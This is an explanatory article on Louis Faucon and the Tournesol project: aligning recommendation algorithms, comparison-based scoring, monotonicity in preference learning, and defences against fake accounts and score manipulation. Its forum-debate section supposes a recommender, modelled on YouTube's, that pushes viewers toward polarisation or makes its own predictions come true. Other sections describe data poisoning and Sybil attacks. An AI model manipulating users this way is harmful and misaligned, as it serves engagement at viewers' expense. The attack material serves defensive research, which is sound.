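# Louis Faucon and Tournesol's collaborative approach to aligning recommendation algorithms

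## Louis Faucon, Tournesol and the case that recommendation is an alignment problem

Tournesol (French for sunflower) is a Swiss nonprofit platform where volunteers judge which YouTube videos deserve a wide audience. Its software turns their judgments into a public score for each video and recommends the videos that score well. The people who run it ultimately want YouTube and other big platforms to use such scores when they choose what to show. Louis Faucon, a computer scientist who trained at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, is the second author of the 2021 paper that introduced the platform. The first author is Lê Nguyên Hoang, a mathematician who runs a science channel on YouTube.

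A recommendation algorithm is the software that chooses which content a platform shows to each user. OECD's *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms* (2025) attributes much of the appeal of social media to these systems, because they use machine learning to fit each feed to its user. Alignment means making an algorithm's objective match what people, on reflection, want from it. The two can easily differ, because a platform funded by advertising has a reason to favour whatever holds attention, and people give their attention to many things they would not, if asked, want more of.

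Faucon came to this work from education research. He was a doctoral student of Pierre Dillenbourg in EPFL's laboratory for computers and learning, according to *Louis Faucon*, a speaker profile from the Applied Machine Learning Days (AMLD) conference. For his thesis, *Learning Analytics for Adaptive and Self-Improving Learning Environments for Inductive Teaching* (Faucon, 2021), he developed teaching software that adapts to each student and improves itself from the data it collects. In one experiment, 222 students sorted images into categories. They relied on different features, and negative feedback changed their habits, but the effect soon faded. Although classrooms are very different from YouTube, the technical task has something in common with Tournesol's, since both involve inferring from a person's choices something the person never states.

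The Tournesol Association dates from April 2021. In VentureBeat's 2022 news report *Researchers turn to crowdsourcing for better YouTube recommendations*, Hoang traced it to five years of discussions with EPFL colleagues about the safety of large-scale algorithms, followed by a year in which he and a few friends built the platform in their spare time. EPFL and two technology companies contributed code. Polytechnique Insights' *Lê Nguyên Hoang* lists him as co-founder and president. The 2021 paper lists the Association as Faucon's only affiliation and ends by appealing for money to hire developers for a project that had relied on volunteers. Faucon's views on recommendation appear in papers with several authors, so the arguments below belong to all of them.

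### The public health argument

The first of those papers, *Recommendation Algorithms, a Neglected Opportunity for Public Health* (Hoang, Faucon and El-Mhamdi, 2020), came before the Association existed. (The journal's header gives 2020; the Tournesol paper cites the article as 2021.) Addressing doctors and health agencies, it argued that discussions of AI in medicine tend to focus on drug discovery and diagnosis and overlook the AI with the widest reach into people's health, which was already running on Facebook, YouTube and Twitter. Internet users spent an average of 144 minutes a day on social media in 2019. Neal Mohan, a YouTube executive, had said that 70% of the site's views came from recommendations. That is the company's own figure, from a January 2018 interview, and much of the later argument depends on it.

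The three authors warn about health misinformation, but they put more weight on the good that recommendation algorithms could do. The World Health Organization had listed vaccine hesitancy among its ten leading health threats in January 2019, a year before COVID-19, and some YouTubers who gave misleading health advice had passed 500,000 subscribers despite hundreds of complaints. The authors also count what people hear and the habits they form among the best available treatments for obesity, mental health problems, and, before there were vaccines, COVID-19. Health agencies already spend heavily on public announcements. Recommendation algorithms can reach billions of people and learn which message works on whom, but hardly anybody was using them to improve public health.

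The best-known evidence is an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users that Adam Kramer and two co-authors published in 2014. According to Hoang and colleagues, removing a tenth of the negative posts from users' news feeds led those users to post more positive things within a week. Because the experiment was controlled, it shows that the feed caused the change. But Kramer and his co-authors described the change as slight, and it was only in the tone of what people posted. The researchers did not measure whether users changed their beliefs, ate better or slept more.

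The paper gives two reasons why a slight effect could become a large one. The first is that even a 1% difference in engagement with a health message adds up across billions of users. The second is that effects may take time to appear. In work at Google that the paper cites, users took weeks or months to change their behaviour after the company altered the placement of advertisements, so a one-week test might miss most of the effect. The arithmetic in the first argument is fine, but the total matters only if the effect being multiplied does, and a billion marginally more cheerful posts would not obviously improve health. The point about time is more promising, though the Google study is about advertisements, and a habit of ignoring them may form quite differently from a belief about vaccines.

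Their evidence for the opportunity comes mostly from experiments with messages, which show bigger effects. In one, people who first wrote an essay about why their most important value mattered to them were more receptive to articles on the risk of AIDS. About 50% of them bought condoms, against about 25% of those who had written about a value of little importance to them. In another, teenagers read a brochure that included warnings about obesity. Afterwards, 65% of those who read about its social risks chose a healthy snack, against 55% of those who read about its health risks. The authors conclude that a campaign has to fit its argument to its audience. Recommendation algorithms do fit content to audiences, but neither study involved one. The authors also cite a trial in which the French slogan about eating five fruits and vegetables a day made teenagers' food choices worse, perhaps because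 it followed an advertisement for junk food and made the junk food feel more acceptable. So a platform that wanted to promote health would first have to find out what works. They see this as a reason for health agencies to run experiments with the platforms, which hold the data.

Faucon and his coauthors acknowledge that misinformation also spreads without recommendation algorithms. The French conspiracy documentary *Hold Up* went viral on Vimeo and through people sharing extracts, and it raised more than 180,000 euros on one crowdfunding site and 150,000 on another. Public WhatsApp groups also carry large amounts of junk news. Switching the algorithms off would therefore not solve the problem, and Faucon and his coauthors do not propose it. This weakens their argument less than it would weaken one that only blamed the algorithms, because a recommendation algorithm can help with a problem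 that it did not create. How much it can help is still a guess. The experiments support the claim that exposure changes behaviour somewhat, but the promise of better health for millions of people remains a hypothesis that is worth funding research to test.

The authors see four obstacles to aligning recommendation algorithms, and the rest of the Tournesol project is largely an attempt to overcome them.

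- **Finding experts.** Algorithms cannot yet tell good information from bad on their own, so people have to judge. But few universities let outside websites check automatically who holds which degree, and publication lists mislead. Eminence is no guarantee either: the physicist Ivar Giaever, a Nobel laureate, rejects the consensus on climate change. The authors suggest pooling many experts and admitting anyone with an email address from a trusted institution, and they concede that nobody will easily agree on who counts as an expert where a question is partly moral.
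- **Asking them well.** Experts are busy. The interface has to be effortless and the questions easy, which led the authors towards asking people to choose between two options.
- **Combining conflicting answers.** Experts disagree, in moral philosophy for instance, and a platform still has to make one decision. The authors turn to voting theory for rules under which honesty is the best strategy and one misplaced grant of trust does little harm.
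- **Getting platforms to adopt the result.** A perfect list of good videos changes little if YouTube ignores it. If YouTube obeys it too strictly, users may leave for less moderated sites such as 4chan or Parler, so the recommended videos must also hold people's interest.

For the last of these, Faucon and his co-authors make a political proposal rather than a technical one. They want health organisations to declare publicly that beneficial recommendation algorithms are a top priority, in the hope that social and legal pressure will follow.

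### The argument from untrusted data

*Tournesol* (Hoang, Faucon and colleagues, 2021) gives another reason for collecting judgments, drawn from computer security. Hoang and colleagues observe that influential algorithms learn from data, much of which strangers put on the web. Whoever controls the data can steer the algorithm, for instance by flooding it with fabricated inputs, a practice known as poisoning. Fake accounts make this easy, and Facebook had removed billions of them in a single year. They therefore conclude that "any algorithm trained on uncontrolled data must not be trusted."

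Research on "Byzantine resilience" designs learning methods that still work when a minority of the data sources behave arbitrarily or maliciously. No method can protect an algorithm when most of its sources are malicious, and the guarantees weaken when honest people differ a lot among themselves. The paper concludes that safety has to begin with the data. It argues that the first step towards safe large-scale algorithms "must be" a large, secure and trustworthy collection of human judgments, and that no learning algorithm was yet safe in 2021 because no such collection existed.

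Faucon and his co-authors connect recommendation to alignment through the objective function, the quantity an algorithm tries to maximise. Engineers have few other ways to influence what a recommendation algorithm does at scale. Faucon and his co-authors see the alignment problem as finding an objective that is safe and desirable to optimise, and a secure database of judgments about what deserves recommendation seems like the material to build one from.

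The conclusion goes further than the premises. If resilient methods can cope with a dishonest minority, then the danger of uncontrolled data grows with the share of sources an attacker might control. On the open web that could be most of them, so the worry is real, but "must not be trusted" is a cautious rule drawn from a theory in which the danger is a matter of degree.

A secure database of judgments would not fully protect a recommendation algorithm that pursued Tournesol's objective. The algorithm would still need to predict how good millions of unjudged videos are, using titles, captions and viewing records that anyone can manipulate. An attacker could therefore make a bad video resemble the good ones without changing any judgments. Protecting the objective prevents one kind of attack, which may be the most important kind, but the paper does not show that it is.

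The argument also applies beyond Tournesol. A platform could pay a random sample of its users to judge videos and keep the results private, which would satisfy the premise at least as well. A public project is also independent of the platform and produces data that outsiders can inspect. But being public means letting strangers contribute, which brings back the problem the project set out to avoid. In 2021 the main safeguard was requiring an email address from a trusted domain, and Hoang and colleagues admit that this doesn't rule out fake accounts and excludes most people who are willing to take part.

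A better reason for asking people may be that what they watch is a poor guide to what they want, and would be even if every YouTube account belonged to an honest person. Researchers at Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, heard from participants who had watched "guilty pleasures", fallen for clickbait, or accidentally clicked on something with millions of views, and who did not want such videos recommended in future. The case for collecting deliberate judgments would therefore stand even if attackers could no longer poison the data.

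Faucon and his co-authors describe using the database of judgments for alignment as arguably the most challenging problem the project raises. They say it is unclear how best to do this, especially when recommendations have to suit individual users and withstand Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its value once it becomes a target. For example, if YouTube rewarded high Tournesol scores, video makers would start trying to raise their scores.

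### Does this bear on advanced AI?

Hoang thinks that it does, and his claim reached the Alignment Forum, a website for research on the risks of advanced AI. *Tournesol, YouTube and AI Risk*, posted there no later than February 2021, reports his view that YouTube's algorithm had a high probability of becoming an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human abilities, within about ten years. The post's author was less sure but set out the case for it. Better recommendations make money, so Google has a reason to keep improving the model. Users upload 500 hours of video every minute, which provides a vast training set, and Google can afford the research.

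The author argued that an algorithm that only suggests videos could still be dangerous, because a small influence on a billion people may matter as much as a strong influence on a few leaders. The post also borrows a thought experiment called Predict-O-Matic, in which a prediction machine learns to make its own predictions come true. An algorithm designed to maximise viewing time might likewise push people towards polarised politics because polarised people are easier to keep watching. One commenter doubted that this incentive exists, because developers usually train such models to predict past data, which predictions can't change. A model would therefore gain nothing by trying to make its forecasts come true. The author agreed that the worry applies more to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own actions, and pointed to published work that had tried a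 method of this kind on YouTube.

One commenter's objection concerned computing costs. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost about 6 cents per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The commenter supposed that a dangerously capable system would be several orders of magnitude bigger and might cost 6 cents per token. Video makers earn perhaps 1 to 3 cents per advertisement viewed. At those prices, the commenter argued, Google would lose money on every recommendation and would stop enlarging the algorithm long before it became dangerous.

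The author replied that the relevant income is YouTube's own, not its video makers', and that the answer depends on whether bigger models keep giving better recommendations. The commenter then made the argument more carefully, supposing that the algorithm's computing bill is already within a factor of ten of the revenue it brings in. Making the model a hundred times bigger would then pay only if revenue rose about thirtyfold, and the commenter found it hard to imagine better-chosen advertisements making people spend thirty times as much. But the commenter became less sure after considering that GPT-3 was about a hundred times the size of GPT-2 and far better. The two never settled whether revenue depends on how many advertisements people see or on how much they buy, though the commenter thought that revenue from views must ultimately depend on purchases, since advertisers pay for sales.

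A simpler objection from the same commenter has held up better. The commenter argued that YouTube is not trying to build an AGI, and that some other rich company that is trying will get there first. The author accepted this.

By December 2026, text of GPT-3's quality costs a tiny fraction of the original six cents, but the commenter's argument that revenue has to keep pace with computing costs does not depend on the price. Hoang's ten-year forecast runs until about 2031, so it has not failed yet, but so far the most capable systems have come from companies that set out to build general models. Google is one of those companies, and its strongest public models, the Gemini series, did not grow out of a video recommender. If recommenders and general models do converge, it will more likely be because a platform uses a general model to choose videos, a route that the 2021 discussion hardly considered.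 That would make the question of what the recommender is optimizing for more pressing.

Hoang also made an argument that does not depend on AGI. In forum comments he called YouTube's algorithm a "simple" manipulative algorithm, which learns that people who click on conspiracy videos stay longer and so offers more of them. He argued that some of this content angers and radicalises viewers, that this anger raises international tension, and that the tension raises the risk of nuclear war, though he granted that the increase in risk might not be dramatic. Every link in that chain is uncertain, including the first. *Is the YouTube algorithm radicalizing you?*, a forum post about a video by the science communicator Jordan Harrod, reports that some studies find a radicalising effect and others do not, and that the studies share weaknesses that are hard to avoid. YouTube did cut the reach of radicalising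 content, but largely by deleting videos, which is moderation rather than recommendation.

The post's fallback argument has held up best. Even if YouTube's algorithm never becomes dangerous in itself, a large set of real human judgments, including mistakes and attempted manipulation, would let researchers test, under realistic conditions, methods for learning what people value. This argument depends on the quality of the data and doesn't require any forecast about YouTube.

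### What the law asks of recommendation algorithms

The hopes for adoption in the public health paper depended on outside pressure, and there was little of it at the time. *Google's ethics is alarming*, a February 2021 post that directs readers to Tournesol, says that the company was under far too little social or legal pressure. A year later Hoang told VentureBeat that the big recommendation algorithms were "neither audited nor auditable by external entities". He said that legislators in Brussels were weakening the passages on recommendation in the draft AI Act, and that the Social Media NUDGE Act, an American bill to slow the spread of harmful content, was stuck in Congress.

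The complaint about audits is now out of date, at least in Europe. The European Union adopted its Digital Services Act in October 2022. The act requires platforms to explain in plain language the main criteria by which they recommend content. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce the risks that their recommendation algorithms create for public health, minors and public debate, pay for an independent audit every year, and give approved researchers access to data. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. The final AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans AI systems that use manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. A feed that merely maximises viewing time probably wouldn't meet that description. In the United States, the NUDGE Act never passed.

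This is real but limited progress on the fourth hurdle. Platforms now have to treat public health as something their algorithms can damage, which is close to what Hoang, Faucon and El-Mhamdi asked health agencies to declare. No rule requires a platform to use anyone's judgment of quality, or specifies whose. The closest thing to an opening is that the largest platforms must offer at least one version of their recommendations that is not based on profiling the user. A ranking by Tournesol's public scores, which do not depend on who is watching, could in principle serve as that version, but so could a list of the newest videos, which takes a platform no effort to produce and requires no agreement about what is good.

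## Asking people which of two videos should be recommended

European law leaves open whose judgment of quality a platform should use. Tournesol asks anyone who is willing to compare two videos they have watched. Contributors choose the pair, and Tournesol's browser extension adds buttons under each YouTube video for judging it straight away or saving it for later. They then move a slider towards the video that algorithms should recommend more widely, and the distance shows how much more. In 2021 the slider ran from 0 (the left video is far better) to 100 (the right one is). A later version, which Hoang and colleagues, including Faucon, described in a 2022 paper, uses whole numbers from −10 to 10, where negative numbers favour the left video and 0 means the two are equally good. Contributors can revise a comparison, and only their latest one for each pair counts. According to VentureBeat,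 they can't see how others voted while they are comparing.

By default, contributors are asked only which of the two videos "should be largely recommended". They can also compare the videos on nine optional criteria: reliable and not misleading, important and actionable, clear and pedagogical, engaging and thought-provoking, layman-friendly, entertaining and relaxing, encourages better habits, diversity and inclusion, and resilience to backfiring risks. A video is resilient to backfiring risks if all sorts of viewers could watch it without much danger of misunderstanding it. The Tournesol wiki defines all nine criteria, but Hoang and colleagues expected most people to rely on the names alone.

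The software scores each criterion separately. Faucon and his co-authors hoped to combine the scores eventually, but doubted that simply adding them up would work. Their reason was that a reasonably reliable video improves on a misleading one far more than an extremely reliable video improves on a reasonably reliable one.

For each answer, contributors can also rate their confidence from 0 to 3 stars. Choosing 0 has the same effect as skipping the question. In a forum comment, Hoang said the default was 2 and raised the possibility of requiring a written comment from anyone who chooses 3.

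### Recommending is not the same as enjoying

The default question asks contributors to put themselves "in the algorithm's shoes" and decide which video deserves more of the limited space in Tournesol's recommendations, because someone can love a video and still think that few other people need to see it. Faucon and his co-authors singled this question out because a recommendation algorithm ultimately has to make the same choice, and because they worried that ten questions would overwhelm newcomers.

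The Tournesol team hoped to get closer to people's volitions, meaning what people would prefer to prefer rather than what they want on impulse. They did not expect the wording of a question to be enough, because they predicted that many contributors would answer without thinking through the side effects of showing a video to millions of people. Tournesol therefore recorded how long each answer took and how the slider moved, in the hope that researchers could learn to tell considered judgments from hasty ones. In 2021 this "volition learning" was a research plan, and the scoring algorithm did not use it.

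Tournesol's question is also about what everybody should see, whereas a volition ordinarily concerns one's own life, as when a person who watches too much football wishes they wanted to watch less. A nurse might want the whole country to watch an explanation of vaccines that she has no need to watch herself, and she might want more piano lessons in her own feed than she would recommend to the world. The question about everybody seems right for a public ranking, but her answers would be an incomplete guide to what she wants from her own feed. The answers also depend on contributors' guesses about how a video will affect strangers, which can be wrong even when contributors are careful.

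### Comparisons or ratings

A simpler design would have asked contributors to rate each video from one to five stars or on a Likert scale, which runs from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Faucon and his co-authors worried that contributors would overuse the ends of such a scale, making the best videos hard to tell apart, and that different people would use the same number to mean different things. For example, if strict reviewers rate the mathematics videos and lenient reviewers rate everything else, mathematics will look less reliable than it is. In a comparison, one person judges both videos, so much of that person's harshness cancels out.

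Some of the problem remains because a slider is also a scale. In the early data, one contributor stayed close to the middle, while another gave more extreme answers about similar videos. Hoang and colleagues expected the resulting differences between the two contributors' scores to reflect style more than real disagreement.

Comparing is also harder because it requires keeping two videos in mind. According to the 2022 paper, fewer contributors may stay as a result, but their judgments might be more thoughtful. The paper also cites research in which comparisons were less likely to exclude people from outside the judge's own group.

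In *The Benefits of Diversity*, Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) asked whether it would be better to collect both ratings and comparisons. They simulated a user dividing a fixed amount of effort between rating and comparing 100 items. Their model treats a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item, whose score it also has to learn. Because the researchers generated the true scores themselves, they could check how well the model recovered them. When a comparison took no more effort than a rating, the mix made little difference, and using only comparisons worked slightly better.

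The researchers then changed the conditions, in ways they consider realistic, to favour a mix of ratings and comparisons. Each comparison used three or eight times as much of the budget as a rating, a few items were far better than the rest, and mistakes about the best items counted most. The simulated user rated items first, and the software used those ratings to pick promising pairs for comparison. Under these conditions, a mix consistently did best. The result was clearest when a comparison used as much of the budget as eight ratings and the items fell into five known groups. The correlation with the true scores, weighted towards the best items, rose from about 0.6 with either kind of answer alone to over 0.9 with both. Any split that gave each kind at least a tenth of the budget worked about equally well.

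None of this used Tournesol's data or any human judgments. The best result also required as much effort as 100,000 ratings, so an even split would have the simulated user rate each item about 500 times. Fageot and colleagues acknowledge that it is unrealistic to collect several independent ratings of one item from the same person. Each answer in that test was only a yes or no, which conveys much less information than a slider. Part of the gain may have come from using ratings to choose which pairs to compare, which a user who made only comparisons could not do.

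Combining quick ratings with comparisons still makes sense for Tournesol, because most of the work of judging a long video is watching it, and rating it afterwards takes only a second or two. The ratings could filter out the poor videos, leaving the comparisons for deciding among the good ones. Only a trial on the platform could show whether real contributors would behave like the simulated ones.

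### From comparisons to one person's scores

Tournesol then turns each contributor's comparisons into individual scores, one for each video the person has compared. In 2021 it did this with the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and resembles the rating system used in chess. The model assumes that each video has a hidden score, and that the chance of the contributor preferring one video to another depends only on the gap between the two videos' scores. A video one point ahead is about 2.7 times as likely to win the comparison as to lose it.

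The software looks for the scores that fit the contributor's judgments best. It does this by minimising a loss, a number that grows as the fit gets worse. For one comparison the 2021 loss was ln(1 + exp(tr)), where t is the left video's score minus the right one's and r is the judgment, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. (The paper's text has r = 1 when the first video wins, but the formula would then push the winner's score down. The slider settles the sign: its left end, which favours the left video, gives r = −1, and the loss then falls as the left video pulls ahead.)

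This loss handles the middle of the slider badly. At r = 0 it equals ln 2 whatever the scores are, so when a contributor carefully judged two videos to be equally good, the comparison had no effect on their scores. Hoang and colleagues pointed this out and called for research on alternatives. Mild preferences had a related problem. For any r other than 0, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the scores widens, so "slightly better" pushed them apart without limit, though less strongly than "far better" did, and only other terms in the calculation limited the gap.

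Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons*, provided the repair that Tournesol uses. (Faucon is not among the authors.) To use their model, one first has to decide how people would judge two equally good items. In the original Bradley-Terry model the answer is a coin toss between a win and a loss. Tournesol instead treats every position on the slider as equally likely, and as one video pulls ahead, the positions that favour it become more likely. With r now running from −10 to 10, the loss for one comparison becomes:

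ln(sinh t / t) + rt/10

Here sinh t is the hyperbolic sine, (eᵗ − e⁻ᵗ)/2. The first term penalises any gap between the two scores, and the second rewards a gap in the direction the contributor chose. When r = 0, only the penalty remains, so rating two videos as equal now pulls their scores together.

Tournesol also needs a prior, an assumption that scores are near zero until comparisons move them. Its strength is 0.02, which adds 0.01 times the square of each score to the loss. For a contributor who has compared only two videos, the two scores are equal and opposite, and the loss is lowest where

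coth t − 1/t + t/100 = −r/10

The function coth t, or cosh t / sinh t, is very close to 1 when t is large. For the strongest judgment in favour of the left video, r = −10, the equation therefore reduces to 1/t = t/100. The gap is 10 points, and the scores are about +5 and −5. Weaker judgments give much smaller gaps:

| Judgment (r) | Left video | Right video |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | +5.0 | −5.0 |
| −9 | +3.1 | −3.1 |
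| −5 | +0.86 | −0.86 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last step of the slider, from −9 to −10, counts for more than twice as much as the first five steps combined. People who usually push it to the end will therefore have far more spread-out scores than people who stay near the middle. This brings back some of the trouble with extreme answers that comparisons were meant to avoid, and Tournesol has to correct for it before combining people's scores into global ones.

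The 21 slider positions were a compromise. In simulations by Fageot and colleagues, finer scales gave more accurate scores, but too many options would make the choice harder for contributors. They also proved that adding or changing one comparison can move a contributor's scores only by a limited amount, which is useful because people misclick. But at Tournesol's settings, the proven limit is about 283 points (the square root of the summed squares of the changes), which is very loose given that the strongest judgment in the table moves the scores by about 7.

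### A guarantee that most preference learning lacks

The 2023 paper also proved that the model is monotone, meaning that a video's individual score never falls when a contributor changes a comparison to favour it more. *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues, 2025) extended the proof to datasets with repeated comparisons of the same pair, and to new comparisons that express the strongest possible judgment.

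An example shows why this last condition matters. Suppose a contributor prefers video A to C and C to B, both times at full strength. With Tournesol's settings, A scores about 7.1, C scores 0 and B scores −7.1. The contributor then compares A with B directly and moves the slider halfway towards A, a judgment of 5. A's score drops to about 2.7, even though the contributor has just called it the better video. The model is working properly, because a 14-point gap implies a judgment above 9, so a 5 is evidence that the gap is smaller. But a contributor who saw the score drop might find it baffling.

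Many other systems that learn from comparisons don't guarantee even the basic property, including very simple ones. In an example adapted from Fageot and colleagues, a program scores each video by multiplying its number of jokes by a weight that the program learns. Video A has one joke, video B has two, and somebody prefers A. The program has to lower the weight to fit this preference, which lowers A's score as well as B's. A could even end up below a video with no jokes that nobody has compared with anything.

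The same problem occurs in language models. Developers often train them on pairs of answers, adjusting the model to favour the one people preferred. Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025) trained six Llama models this way for *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, another paper that Faucon did not co-write. They used a common method called direct preference optimization and tracked the scores of both answers at each step. Sometimes the preferred answer's score fell or the rejected answer's score rose. Other researchers had already seen preferred answers become less likely after training.

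Bareilles and colleagues proved that a weaker property holds for a broad class of methods, including this one. If a fully trained model, at a well-behaved minimum of its loss, takes in one more full-strength judgment with a very small weight, the gap between the two answers' scores does not shrink. But both scores can still fall, as long as the rejected answer's score falls at least as much. If both answers become less likely, the model must be giving more probability to answers outside that comparison. The researchers found a condition that would prevent the preferred answer's score from falling, but it becomes harder to satisfy as the number of possible answers grows, and that number grows exponentially with answer length. They think it highly unlikely that any language model trained on comparisons meets this condition.

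They worry that people who see their honest answers backfire will start answering tactically. Tournesol needs trustworthy judgments, so it has good reason to prefer a model with the stronger guarantee. However, the generalized Bradley-Terry model learns each video's score separately and gives a score of zero to any video a contributor has never compared, even if they rate other videos from the same channel highly. In 2025, Fageot and colleagues proposed models that address this problem. In one version, a video's score is the sum of a score for its channel and a correction for the video itself, and they proved that this model is still monotone. On synthetic data, models of this kind recovered the true scores more accurately than the original did when they had good information about how the items were related, especially when there were few comparisons.

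## Combining judgments so that a hostile minority cannot control the result

Tournesol has to combine contributors' individual scores into one public score per video. An average would be easy to manipulate because the most extreme contributor would have the most influence. If nine people score a video 1 and a tenth person's score is −100, the average is about −9.

In 2021 Hoang and colleagues, Faucon among them, used a rule they called "one voter, one unit force". Each contributor pulls a video's global score towards their own individual score, and the pull is equally strong however far apart the two scores are. A kind of spring pulls the global score back towards zero, harder the further it moves away. The global score ρ settles where these forces balance, which is the value that minimises

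Σ w |θ − ρ| + ρ²

Here θ is a contributor's individual score for the video and w is the strength of that person's pull. For someone who had compared the video R times, w was R/(R + 3), which is always below 1. Three comparisons gave half the maximum pull and nine gave three quarters. This ceiling mattered because a few enthusiasts had made most of the comparisons. A single contributor, however active, could not lift a video above 0.5. With many contributors, the spring has little effect and the global score approaches the median.

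The median also gives people little reason to lie. Suppose three contributors score a video 1, 2 and 5, so the median is 2. The third wants a higher result, but reporting 100 instead of 5 changes nothing, and reporting 0 lowers the median to 1. A method is called strategyproof if telling the truth is everyone's best strategy, and there was a theorem to this effect for the general framework Tournesol had adopted.

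Hoang and colleagues admitted that the theorem "does not quite apply" to Tournesol. It requires a loss under which enough honest answers determine a person's true scores, and the loss for the slider did not meet that requirement. More importantly, the theorem concerns people who report each score separately, whereas Tournesol's contributors compare videos. Each comparison affects two scores, so someone who wants to promote a video might gain by understating how good its rival is. Hoang and colleagues claimed only that the rule suggests "a reasonable amount of strategyproofness" and left the rest to future research.

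The calculation was also hard to analyse because it computed individual and global scores together, so the crowd's opinion influenced each person's own scores. Solidago, the software that later replaced it, works in six separate steps. It sets a trust level for each account, estimates individual scores, assigns voting rights, puts everyone's scores on a common scale, combines them, and converts the result for display. Hoang and colleagues describe it in the 2024 version of the paper they first posted in 2022. Faucon is a co-author, but the names after Hoang's are in alphabetical order, so their order doesn't indicate his share of the work.

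### Deciding which accounts to trust

Limiting each contributor's influence doesn't help if one person can gain more by opening a thousand accounts, which is called a Sybil attack. Hoang and colleagues wrote in 2021 that nobody had a reliable way to check, at scale, that each account belongs to a different person. Tournesol instead relies on a hand-made list of trusted email domains where fake accounts seem hard to create in bulk, such as those of EPFL, the World Health Organization and Reporters Without Borders. The list excludes Gmail, as well as personal domains, where the owner or a hacker could create any number of addresses.

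In 2021 only verified contributors affected the global scores. Solidago lets trust spread further through vouches, in which one user states that another account is a real person's only account. In the 2024 paper, an account with an approved email address starts with a trust of 1, the maximum. (Tournesol's *Pipeline*, which documents the software's default settings, lists 0.8 instead.) The algorithm, LipschiTrust, then divides each user's trust among the accounts they vouch for, plus five imaginary vouches for nobody, so a user's only vouch has a weight of 1/6. Trust also shrinks by a fifth each time it is passed on, so a fully trusted user who vouches for one person passes on 0.8/6, or about 0.13. A newcomer would need eight such vouches to become fully trusted.

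The five imaginary vouches reduce how much each new vouch weakens a person's earlier ones. When someone who has vouched for one friend vouches for a second, the weight of the first vouch falls only from 1/6 to 1/7, instead of by half, and the total trust passed on rises.

Suppose a dishonest but fully trusted user creates a thousand accounts and vouches for them all. Together the accounts receive slightly less than 0.8. They can gain more by vouching for one another, but each round of vouching loses at least a fifth of the trust, and the sum 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + … never exceeds 4. In general, removing one user's vouches changes the total trust on the platform by at most four times that user's own trust. One corrupt insider can therefore create at most the equivalent of four extra people, however many accounts they open. This protects the platform well when only a few users vouch for fake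 accounts, but not when honest users are often wrong about whether their friends have second accounts, which few people can check.

### What an untrusted account can do

Since most willing contributors have no trusted email address, Solidago gives untrusted accounts some influence over each video and caps the total. Among the people who have scored a video, it raises the lowest voting rights to a common floor, which can be no higher than 1. The total amount added can't exceed 2 plus a tenth of those people's combined trust. (A judgment that a contributor keeps private counts half.)

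If fifty untrusted accounts are the only ones to have scored a video, they share a total of 2 voting rights, or 0.04 each. If ten fully trusted users have scored it too, the fifty share 3, or 0.06 each. Once a group of untrusted accounts has reached the cap, adding more accounts doesn't increase its total. But the cap doesn't limit one or two untrusted accounts alone on a video, so each gets full voting rights, the same as a professor with a verified address. This is welcoming to newcomers, but it also gives an attacker about as much power as an honest person on videos that hardly anyone has scored.

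### Putting people on a common scale

A score of 3 from one contributor may mean the same as a 0.5 from another, partly because some people push the slider further than others. Calicarpa's slide deck *Secure stats* gives the joking example of the Marseille reviewer, who is addicted to exaggerating, and the Parisian reviewer, who is addicted to complaining.

The other, more fundamental reason is that comparisons show only how far apart videos are, and Tournesol's method for learning individual scores makes each contributor's add up to zero. Someone who has compared only superb lectures and someone who has compared only conspiracy videos therefore both have scores centred on zero. Combining these scores directly would rank the best conspiracy video above a typical lecture.

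The remedy is to multiply each person's scores by one number and add another. Suppose a long-standing contributor scores two videos 3 and 1, while a newcomer scores them 0.5 and −0.5. The newcomer's gap is half as wide, so Solidago would double the newcomer's scores, to 1 and −1, and then add 2, which makes the two sets of scores match. This takes two shared videos, because one would show how far to shift the scores but not how much to stretch them. With real data, the shared videos imply conflicting adjustments, and Solidago combines these in a way that limits how much any one person can distort the result.

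This step adapts an algorithm called Mehestan. Calicarpa's simplified version of the theorem behind Mehestan assumes that every two voters have scored two items in common and that each item has enough voters. Under these conditions, if all voters have the same preferences, Mehestan recovers them even though each voter used a different scale. The first condition is hard to meet when volunteers choose freely among YouTube's videos. Tournesol eases the problem by using up to 100 of its most active trusted users as a reference group. It fits their scales to one another and then fits everybody else's to theirs. This saves much computing and prevents a flood of new accounts from shifting the common scale. It also gives extra influence to the most active users, whose scales determine what counts as a big difference between two videos.

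Solidago then shifts the scores so that about 15% of them fall below zero, which assumes that 15% of rated videos are worse than a random one. The figure is low because Hoang and colleagues noticed in 2021 that contributors mostly rated videos they thought especially worth recommending, so a random YouTube video would probably rank near the bottom of those rated. The next step pulls the scores of videos with few ratings towards zero. If zero were the score of the average rated video, an obscure video would start level with videos that somebody had picked out as worth recommending. The 15% figure is a guess about the videos nobody rated, and a different guess would change how new videos rank against established ones.

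### Why dislikes count for more

The step that combines the scores keeps the 2021 model of forces and a spring but makes the pulls unequal. A contributor whose score is below the global score pulls it down with a force equal to their voting right, while one whose score is above it pulls it up with only a quarter of their voting right. The spring pulls the global score back toward zero with a force of ten times that score.

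If ten contributors with full voting rights all score a video 2, with no uncertainty about their scores, they pull its global score upwards with a combined force of 2.5, which the spring balances at 0.25. For display, Solidago converts a score z into 100z/√(1 + z²), which keeps every result between −100 and 100, so the public sees 24. If one hostile contributor then scores the video −5, the net upward force falls to 1.5, the global score to 0.15, and the displayed score to 15.

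That drop of 0.1 is the most that Solidago permits. Under a property called Lipschitz resilience, a contributor can, by taking part, move a global score by at most a fixed constant, here 0.1, times their voting right. A score of −500 would have lowered the global score no more than −5. The ten fans couldn't have gained by exaggerating either, since scoring the video 0.3 would have produced the same 0.25. This limit covers only this step, with everyone's scaled scores held fixed. A member of the reference group can also affect the result through other people's scales, where separate limits apply.

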